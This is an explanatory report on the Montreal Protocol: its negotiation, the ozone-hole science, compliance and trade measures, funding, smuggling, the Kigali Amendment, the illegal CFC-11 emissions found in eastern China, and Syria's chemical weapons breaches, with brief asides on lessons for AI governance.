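International talks on a treaty began in 1982, and the countries soon split into two camps, each wanting the world to adopt what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFC sprays. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, proposed a cap on the capacity of CFC factories. Its factories were running well below capacity, so they could have raised output considerably under such a cap. UNEP (1986) later warned in a workshop paper that a capacity cap could also impose economic costs unless companies could trade permits.

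Neither camp gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Its parties agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring, exchange information, and adopt policies against activities that might harm the ozone layer. CFCs appeared only in an annex listing substances thought capable of affecting the ozone layer. The delegates also asked UNEP to arrange further talks on a protocol.

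The Vienna Convention was a framework convention, like the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, to which states later added the ban on blinding lasers. Some writers have proposed the same form for AI. In an essay on the protocol, the researcher Jehn argues that states could more easily agree to share data and meet regularly because these arrangements carried no commitments. The arrangements then saved time when the evidence changed. But an agreement to keep talking does not oblige anyone to agree on limits later, and within two months states had a new reason to hurry.

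### A hole the models had missed

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s and was below 200 in 1984. At ground-level pressure, 100 units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick, so the layer had shrunk from about three millimetres to less than two. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin pointed out in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that recent models had suggested only small changes for at least the next decade. Shanklin recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he first thought the loss was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica".

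The team suggested that chlorine was responsible but could not prove it. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, describe three competing explanations:

- Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone, helped by the extreme cold.
- The circulation of the air had changed, so that air poor in ozone was rising from below.
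- Activity on the sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

No one had the measurements to choose between them, so the negotiators relied mainly on global forecasts from models that had failed to predict the hole.

### What the cuts seemed to be worth

In May 1987 the American government had to decide how large a cut to support. Thomas Moore, of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wanted the cabinet's briefing to include an estimate of costs and benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), he drafted a paragraph for the briefing based on the EPA's assessment of health risks. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) credits the analysis with helping to settle the argument inside the administration.

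The estimate counted deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. A freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 of these deaths, and a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700, according to the text published by the National Security Archive. After giving each life a standard value and discounting future benefits, the economists valued the further cut at $106 billion in 1987 dollars, or about $1.35 million for each death prevented. At the same average value, the freeze and first cut would be worth about $1.3 trillion. The economists judged that the benefits were much larger than the costs of control.

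Moore called the estimate a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops and wildlife. It also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, so it would overstate the number of cancers if they spent less time in the sun. The interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. The result also depended on the ozone models and on how fast CFC use would have grown. But the benefits were so large that a cut could be justified even if the estimate was substantially wrong. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for cabinet members, described the costs of inaction as potentially enormous. Reagan overruled the objectors in his cabinet and backed a treaty.

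### The bargain of September 1987

The United States had entered the negotiations asking for eventual cuts of up to 95 per cent. The European Community at first preferred a freeze, then offered a cut of 20 per cent. West Germany and Denmark wanted to go further, while Britain, France and Italy, which had large producers, resisted. Twenty-four countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to a cut of 50 per cent.

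Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and by 50 per cent from mid-1998. They also had to apply the same freeze to halons, the bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from the records of a few factories and customs offices without tracking individual products such as refrigerators.

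Several other terms answered the concerns of particular governments.

| Government | Main concern | What the protocol offered |
|---|---|---|
| European Community | Being treated as a single market | Its members could meet the consumption limit jointly |
| Japan | Keeping CFC-113, a solvent its electronics industry needed | The limit covered the weighted total of the five CFCs, so a country could cut some more than others |
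| Soviet Union | CFC plants already in its five-year plan | It could add their output to its 1986 level if it finished them by the end of 1990 and used no more than 0.5 kg per person |
| China and India | Affordable refrigerators, and help to pay for substitutes | Developing countries using less than 0.3 kg per person could delay the cuts by ten years, but had no firm promise of money |

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol. Together they had about 1.9 billion people, so at 0.3 kg of CFCs per person they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of world consumption in 1986. That growth could have cancelled most of the cuts made by other countries.

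The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, as planned. This required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The threshold reassured each government that it would not have to cut production while most of its competitors stayed outside. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union consumed enough to block the treaty alone.

The parties also agreed to review the limits regularly in light of new evidence. If they could not reach consensus, they could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, provided the states in favor accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. The decision would also bind the states that had voted against it. Limits on new chemicals needed an amendment, which each state was free to reject. The talks on conventional weapons, which ran by consensus, had no such procedure.

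The review mattered because the negotiators had agreed on little else. *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (International Science Council, 2022) summarises work by the political scientists Charles Sabel and David Victor, who describe the consensus on the risks as thin. Delegates could accept a moderate cut without settling the science because they expected to revise the cut later.

### What the Antarctic flights settled

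While the delegates were finishing the text, scientists were flying a high-altitude research aircraft, the ER-2, into the ozone hole from southern Chile. On 23 August 1987, just after the sun returned from the polar winter, they measured high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO), the product of the first of the two reactions, but ozone was still almost normal. By 16 September, the day of the signing in Montreal, about two-thirds of the ozone at the aircraft's altitude had gone, and ozone fell almost exactly in step with the rise in chlorine monoxide from place to place.

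The flights also counted against the other two theories. If air had been rising from below, it would have brought more of the long-lived gases found there, but their levels stayed about the same while ozone fell. The solar theory required extra nitrogen oxides, but the instruments found unusually low levels.

The models had not predicted the hole because they left out reactions on ice. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form. Stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas, which the first spring sunlight splits into atoms. Two ClO molecules can then combine, and sunlight can break the pair apart, freeing the chlorine without the loose oxygen atoms that the original cycle needs. Hartmann and colleagues still listed open questions, such as exactly how fast these reactions occur and whether similar losses could happen elsewhere.

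In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA, released its main conclusions. It found strong evidence that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, and by more in winter, but said only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of this loss. The panel rejected earlier reports of a worldwide loss of about 1 per cent a year because they rested on false assumptions about how part of the satellite instruments had worn.

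### Why the producers changed sides

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs but earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them. Governments had few producers to persuade, and most of them could survive without CFCs. A company that sells little except AI models would have much more to lose from a limit on them.

American producers first changed their position in September 1986, when their trade alliance accepted a limit on the growth of CFC production and DuPont called for international controls. This was a year before the flights, so new evidence about the hole cannot explain it. A more likely reason is that a lawsuit by an environmental group had required the EPA to decide by 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. If American companies were going to face limits anyway, they wanted their foreign competitors to face them too.

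The evidence seems to have mattered more in 1988. Three senators asked DuPont to keep its 1970s promise and stop producing CFCs, and on 4 March its chairman refused. The Ozone Trends Panel published its conclusions on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The British producer ICI remained sceptical even after the protocol was signed, according to Andersen and colleagues.

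Sources disagree about why CFC producers gave in. Jehn takes the common view that they already had substitutes to sell, and adds that DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to profit. The law professor Edward Parson calls this story almost entirely wrong in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), and argues that the threat of deep cuts drove companies to develop alternatives.

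The dates mostly support Parson. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s, stopped around 1980 when regulation seemed less likely, and started again in 1986. Chemists already knew of several promising compounds, but no company was making them in the quantities needed. In 1987, a team of experts convened by the EPA estimated that these compounds would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Few customers would have paid that while CFCs remained freely available. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, an audit report for Congress, states that in November 1988 the EPA had only just worked out how to assess the substitutes' safety, and companies were still testing the leading ones.

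Jehn is right that DuPont could hope to gain from limits on CFCs, which would create a market for more expensive chemicals that few competitors could make. But the company also took the risk that customers would find ways to do without fluorocarbons altogether, as many did. Andersen and colleagues estimate that new fluorinated chemicals took over only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-depleting ones. Industry statements about substitutes had also been unreliable. European spray-can makers insisted that they had no alternatives, although the cans they sold in America contained no CFCs.

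### The full phase-out

A 50 per cent cut could slow the build-up of chlorine but not stop it. By Molina and Rowland's reasoning, halving emissions would only halve the eventual concentration, leaving it 5 to 15 times higher than the early 1970s level. A summary of the science in UNEP (1989) reported further ozone losses in the northern hemisphere and the same potentially destructive chemistry over the Arctic. The European Community had by then dropped its resistance and agreed to give up CFCs by the end of the century.

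In London in June 1990, the parties agreed that industrial countries would stop producing the original CFCs, and halons except for essential uses, by 2000. They also added more CFCs and two chlorine solvents to the protocol, carbon tetrachloride (to end by 2000) and methyl chloroform (by 2005). Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, and the parties set up a fund to pay their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, partly for the money and partly because the protocol restricted trade with non-members.

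## How the CFC phase-out was enforced and what it achieved, 1990 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of a chemical a country makes and buys, rather than how much escapes into the air, because nobody could have measured the leaks from millions of refrigerators and spray cans.

### Counting tonnes

A government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is set at 1 for CFC-11. The protocol also assigns 1 to CFC-12, 0.8 to CFC-113 and 10 to halon 1301. HCFC-22, one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that replaced CFCs in many air conditioners, has a value of only 0.055 because most of it breaks down before reaching the ozone layer.

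Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, exports 300 of them and imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports:

1,000 × 1 + 200 × 0.8 − 300 × 1 = 860 ODP tonnes

The country that buys the 300 exported tonnes counts them as its own consumption. If that country had not joined the protocol, no country would have counted them, so since 1993 exporters have not been allowed to subtract sales to non-members.

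Governments may leave out of the formula any quantity they destroy by an approved method or that a factory uses up as feedstock (raw material for another chemical). The formula also excludes chemicals already inside equipment, so the owner of a refrigerator built in 1985 could keep it until it broke. This exclusion made the limits easier to accept but delayed their effect on the atmosphere.

### Tightening the limits

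In 1990 the parties changed the voting rule for adjustments, which are decisions that tighten limits on listed chemicals and bind every party without ratification. An adjustment still needs a two-thirds majority, but that majority must now include most of the developing countries and most of the others, so neither group can outvote the other.

Industrial countries' deadlines moved quickly under this system.

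| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five CFCs | Halve by mid-1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs.

The parties agreed on all of this without a vote. In July 2026 the head of the protocol's secretariat still hoped to avoid the first vote in the protocol's history, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The voting rule may still have helped the parties agree, because a government that knows others can outvote it has a reason to bargain.

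The parties review the limits at least every four years, after panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains that the experts present options without recommending a policy, and do not represent governments or companies. The technology panel has still recruited people from industry, because journals had not yet covered the newest substitutes. These experts might favour their employers, but they know where a factory can replace a chemical. A company probably finds it harder to claim that no substitute exists when a competitor's engineer is on the panel.

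### Reports and breaches

Each party has nine months after the end of each year to report what it made, imported and exported. The protocol has no inspectors like those of the chemical weapons treaty. The Stimson Center notes that some reports are late or unverified, although agencies such as the World Bank confirm some of the data in countries where they run projects.

Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on what governments report. Monitoring stations measure the concentration of each gas, and scientists use it to calculate how much the world is releasing. In 2018 they detected emissions of CFC-11 that no government had reported. This method works well for global emissions, but tracing emissions to a country requires a station downwind of it, and large regions have none. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations, mainly for developing countries, but could not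 agree on how to run them.

A committee of ten parties handles breaches. Many cases begin when a government reports its own breach, because it can then ask for help. The committee works out a timetable for the country to return to compliance and sends it to the annual meeting of all the parties. The meeting can approve assistance, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) recorded nine such decisions at one meeting.

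The hardest early case was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied foreign aid for its factories to a timetable and better data. Russia objected to the restrictions, but it closed its last CFC plants in 2000 with the help of that aid. The restrictions and aid don't fully explain the closures, because the Russian chemical industry was also shrinking.

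The parties did not suspend any member's right to trade in a group of controlled chemicals until November 2025, when they barred North Korea from buying or selling HCFCs. At the same meeting, delegates argued late into the night over which country should represent Eastern Europe on the compliance committee (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). The parties settled the committee's membership only in July 2026, at a special meeting.

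### Trade with outsiders

The protocol also penalised countries for staying out. Members stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but dropped the idea as impractical. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the limits.

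The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such measures changed what each government stood to gain from joining. A small model based on this argument has ten identical countries. Cutting its CFCs costs a country 3 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1.

Without trade measures, a country that joins pays 3 and gets back 1 from its own cut, so it loses 2 whatever the others do. All ten therefore stay out and gain nothing, although each would gain 10 − 3 = 7 if they all joined.

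Now suppose an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for every member. If k other countries have joined, staying out costs 0.5k and joining still costs 2, so joining is better when k is more than 4.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining (k − 2) | Payoff from staying out (k − 0.5k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

With trade measures, a treaty is stable with either no members or every country in it, because the measures keep a large treaty together but give the first few countries no reason to join. A minimum-participation clause solves that problem. If there are ten countries and the treaty takes effect only once six have ratified it, an early member has no obligations while it waits. When the sixth joins, each member has five partners and would lose by leaving, and the remaining four countries would gain by joining. The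 Montreal Protocol's clause required ratification by eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption. Counting consumption made sense because exclusion from trade hurts more when the members have large markets.

The model leaves out differences in countries' size and in how much they trade, and the fact that some cheat after joining. In the model, members also lose nothing when they cut off an outsider. In practice their exporters lose customers, and if the loss is large enough, nobody will believe the threat to cut off trade. These losses were small for CFCs, which went into a fairly narrow range of goods. The model also exaggerates the temptation to stay out, at least for the United States, where government economists had judged that the health benefits of cuts far exceeded the costs.

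Some countries' behaviour fits Barrett's account. South Korea, which exported electronics and cars, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits anyway. The Stimson Center calls the trade restrictions a significant incentive. It is hard to tell how significant they were, because China and India joined only after the parties had also promised money.

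### The Multilateral Fund

That money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990. Industrial countries pay into it, and it covers the extra costs that developing countries face in meeting the limits. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs but will save $500,000 in running costs, the extra cost is $1.5 million. The fund pays less if a company from an industrial country owns part of the factory.

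Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the fund's executive committee. A decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set conditions or approve spending alone. Contributions had totalled $5 billion by November 2023, a modest sum for a programme that had helped change factories and repair shops across most of the world for more than thirty years.

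The parties agree on a new budget every three years. For 2024 to 2026 they approved almost $1 billion, the most ever. On 7 November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, and the Ozone Secretariat, which services the treaty, confirms the figure. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks that the technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The agreed budget is therefore 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. The secretariat describes the package as adequate, but many delegates said it did not match real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

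Donors had objected to the estimate since July. The European Union, Japan, Canada and the United States wanted the panel to base it on countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum they were allowed. The panel conceded that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 developing countries yet to ratify the latest amendment would all do so. The United States had also said repeatedly that the previous budget was too high, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA).

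The unspent $335 million partly supports the donors' judgment, although money can also go unspent because projects are slow to start. Developing countries must end nearly all use of HCFCs by 1 January 2030, the day after this budget ends. If the donors are wrong, countries will probably start missing deadlines soon afterwards.

### Smugglers

Industrial countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, but millions of their cars still had air conditioners that needed CFC-12. Developing countries could legally make it until 2010, and Russian factories were still producing it. In the United States, a tax on CFCs added to the incentive to smuggle. By 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound, roughly seven to nine times the price of CFCs before the phase-out.

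Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which importers could still bring in legally, or declared that shipments were bound for another country and then sold them on the way. Estimates of the illegal supply in the United States in the mid-1990s were around 10,000 tonnes a year. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second to cocaine by value among goods smuggled through the port.

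The parties responded in 1997 by requiring every member to license imports and exports of the chemicals. Officials could then compare one country's export licences with another's import licences. Prosecutions also helped, but falling demand probably mattered more in the end, as owners scrapped their old cars. Smuggling of newer refrigerants continues. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on stronger measures, partly because they were divided over whether the secretariat should report on sales through online marketplaces.

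### Strawberries, aircraft and feedstocks

Some users obtained exemptions. The parties allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban, because patients needed the inhalers and manufacturers had to test substitutes for safety. Airlines still use halon 1301 to fight fires on aircraft. Such exemptions delayed the phase-out for particular uses without casting doubt on the general limit.

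Methyl bromide was harder to phase out. Farmers inject this gas into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the protocol in 1992 and later agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005. But they allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, where a grower had no technically and economically feasible alternative and going without would significantly disrupt the market.

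American growers lobbied hard under this rule. For 2005, when methyl bromide use was supposed to end, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, up from the 30 per cent it had been allowed the year before. The exemptions then shrank each year, and the last Californian strawberry growers gave up theirs after 2016. Inhaler makers had to show that patients' health depended on a CFC, but growers could argue from cost, and disputes about cost can much more easily go on for years. The protocol still sets no limit on methyl bromide for fumigating traded goods against pests.

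The exemption for feedstocks has mattered more than negotiators expected. They assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would leak and that factories would need less of them over time. Reimann, Western and colleagues found both assumptions wrong in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent of feedstocks now leak, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If the mix of chemicals has stayed the same, emissions are roughly 19 times what the negotiators' assumption implied for 2000, because the leak rate is seven times the assumed one and use is 2.6 times its 2000 level.

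Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but postponed a decision. Feedstock producers have a stronger case for an exemption than strawberry growers did, because their chemicals become other products and most never reach the air. Tighter seals and better record-keeping might fix much of the problem without a ban.

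### What happened to the ozone layer

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. This figure covers only controlled uses, so it excludes feedstocks and old equipment. The atmosphere responds far more slowly because CFCs last for decades. When scientists published their 2022 assessment, ozone-destroying chlorine had fallen 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak and bromine 14.5 per cent from its 1999 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*.

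The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes a larger fall over Antarctica, of about a third since 2000. The first figure compares chlorine with its peak, but this one appears to measure how far these gases have returned towards their level before the ozone hole.

The 2022 assessment expected that, if countries kept to current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Reimann and colleagues put the delayed recovery outside the polar regions at about 2073, which implies an original date of 2066 instead of 2040. They must be using a different measure of recovery, so the length of the delay is more informative than their final date. A summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of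 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. At the hole's worst point that year, Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole averaged 25 million square kilometres between early September and the end of October, the seventh largest area since satellite records began in 1979. Chlorine had not risen between the two years. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the change mainly to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air inside cold. It also notes that ozone levels within the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

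Scientists can partly separate the effects of weather and chlorine on the ozone hole by estimating how large a given year's hole would have been with more chlorine. The 2025 hole would have been more than a million square miles (2.6 million square kilometres) larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

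### The world without the protocol

Researchers have also modelled what would have happened if no government had acted. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which the use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In that world, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2020, and 67 per cent by 2065. Atmospheric scientist Laura Revell, quoted by Axios, describes a similar result, with the ozone layer almost entirely destroyed by mid-century.

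Like UNEP's estimate of avoided warming, these results depend on the assumption that emissions would have grown unchecked. At 3 per cent a year, emissions double about every 23 years. Much of the simulated damage therefore comes late, after decades in which skin cancer rises and governments do nothing. Some governments would surely have acted on their own, as the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries did with spray cans in the 1970s, so the protocol should get credit for only part of the difference between the worlds with and without it.

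The Montreal Protocol still deserves a large share of the credit. Early national bans did not stop other uses of CFCs from growing, and producers in countries without limits could have supplied the rest of the world. The fall in atmospheric CFCs is also unusually clear evidence of a treaty's effect, because these gases have no significant natural source and could only have declined if people released less. Substitutes made this reduction possible, but manufacturers had little reason to develop them until they expected limits on CFCs.

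### The Kigali Amendment

Many factories replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but trap far more heat, tonne for tonne, than carbon dioxide. In 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. On 15 October that year, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the protocol.

The Kigali Amendment uses the same formula for consumption but weights each tonne by its effect on the climate. It does not require any country to give up HFCs completely. Industrial countries must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries started with a freeze in 2024 and must reach an 80 per cent cut by 2045. A smaller group, including India and several hot countries, starts in 2028 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2047.

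The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. It projects that the amendment's schedule of cuts will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050, avoiding 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. One year's fall is weak evidence of a lasting decline, the deepest cuts are still to come, and demand for air conditioning is rising quickly. But almost all parties have met their first targets.

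By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, allAfrica reported. The rest face no penalty until 2033, when members will begin restricting HFC trade with them.

One of these gases, HFC-23, is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and factories are supposed to destroy it as far as practicable. But atmospheric measurements imply that the world releases 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year more than reports and factory data can explain. The protocol counts a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the unexplained emissions are equivalent to about 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Experts have found no new industry that could account for them. In November 2026 the parties asked scientists for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their atmospheric data, but did not require them to.

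## Breaches of the treaties and withdrawals from them, 2012 to 2026

### New CFC-11 in the air

Emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, even though the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop making CFCs by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. From then on, CFC-11 should have come only from old refrigerators and insulating foam, and emissions should have fallen each year.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated emissions from air samples that an American government agency takes at remote sites. They assumed that a CFC-11 molecule lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 1.7 per cent of the gas (1 ÷ 57.5) breaks down each year. With no emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by only 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of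 what was lost. From 2015 to 2017 it fell by 0.4 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing roughly three-quarters.

This rough calculation leaves out how air circulates. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13 per cent. In more detailed models, unusual winds also appeared to have slowed the decline, and the true increase might be as little as half that size.

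Other measurements pointed to a source in Asia. Most emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in CFC-11 concentration between north and south had grown by 50 per cent. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia. The team considered whether old foam could be leaking faster, but that would have required the share escaping each year to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

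Measurements in Hawaii were taken too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there take frequent readings, which jump when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather models to trace where that air had been. Some of them explain the method in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The rest could have come from regions where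 no station was near enough to detect it.

EIA campaigners had already visited Chinese makers of insulating foam in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to the group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement, though its inspectors found far less illegal production than the air samples implied.

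Emissions then fell quickly. Scientists reported in 2021 that the world had released 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less in 2019 than in 2018, returning emissions to about their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2017 average. The illegal production will still add to emissions for decades, because an estimated 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of the new gas remained in foam at the start of 2020 and will slowly leak out.

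Exposure probably helped end the breach, but the timing leaves some doubt. In eastern China, emissions of two other chemicals linked to making CFC-11 fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so production may have started to drop in 2017, before Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018. The protocol's members never formally found China in breach and imposed no trade restrictions on it. The Chinese government had little reason to damage its reputation by protecting small foam makers.

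### HFC-23, a gap nobody has closed

The same kind of measurement has been much less effective against HFC-23, the by-product that factories are supposed to destroy. China and India, the main producers, had reported destroying nearly all of theirs by 2017. But measurements implied that the world released about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, more than in any earlier year. In 2026 measured emissions were still far above the level expected from reports.

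A factory that vents HFC-23 leaves less evidence than one that makes illegal CFC-11. Foam makers had to buy their CFC-11 from somebody, so investigators could pose as customers. Nobody buys unwanted HFC-23, and a factory can release it by not running its incinerator while lawfully making its main product. More monitoring stations would help to locate the source, but the November 2026 talks on them, which also covered funding and liability, ended without a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A government that suspects its own factories has a reason not to host a station, though the disagreement may have had more to do with money.

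### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared weapons at 26 sites. By the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

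Survivors and doctors described the attacks and posted videos of them, but it was hard to get an official finding of who was responsible. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations did have that mandate, and in October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that had killed about 90 people. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its veto in the Security Council to block the renewal of the team's mandate.

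In June 2018 the OPCW's conference of member states, where no country has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation its own team for identifying attackers. The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks in March 2017 on Lataminah, a town in Hama province. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of them and dropped chlorine on the town's hospital in the other. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and to correct its original declaration, and Syria did neither.

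In April 2021, four years after the attacks on Lataminah, the members of the OPCW suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the organisation. The motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Newsday reported that the OPCW had never punished a member in this way. Syria remained bound by the convention and could still attend meetings.

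L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, and there is little sign that it changed the government's behaviour. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, Syria's current envoy dates the last documented use of chemical weapons to 5 December 2024. That was three days before rebels overthrew Assad. Reported attacks became much rarer after 2018, but by then American, British and French missiles had struck Syrian chemical sites, and Assad had retaken most of the towns his forces had gassed.

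Syria's new government opened sites and records to inspectors, who confirmed that Assad's declaration had been false. The OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 sites beyond the 26 he had declared. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria added more facilities, munitions and materials to its declaration in June 2026, and that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August.

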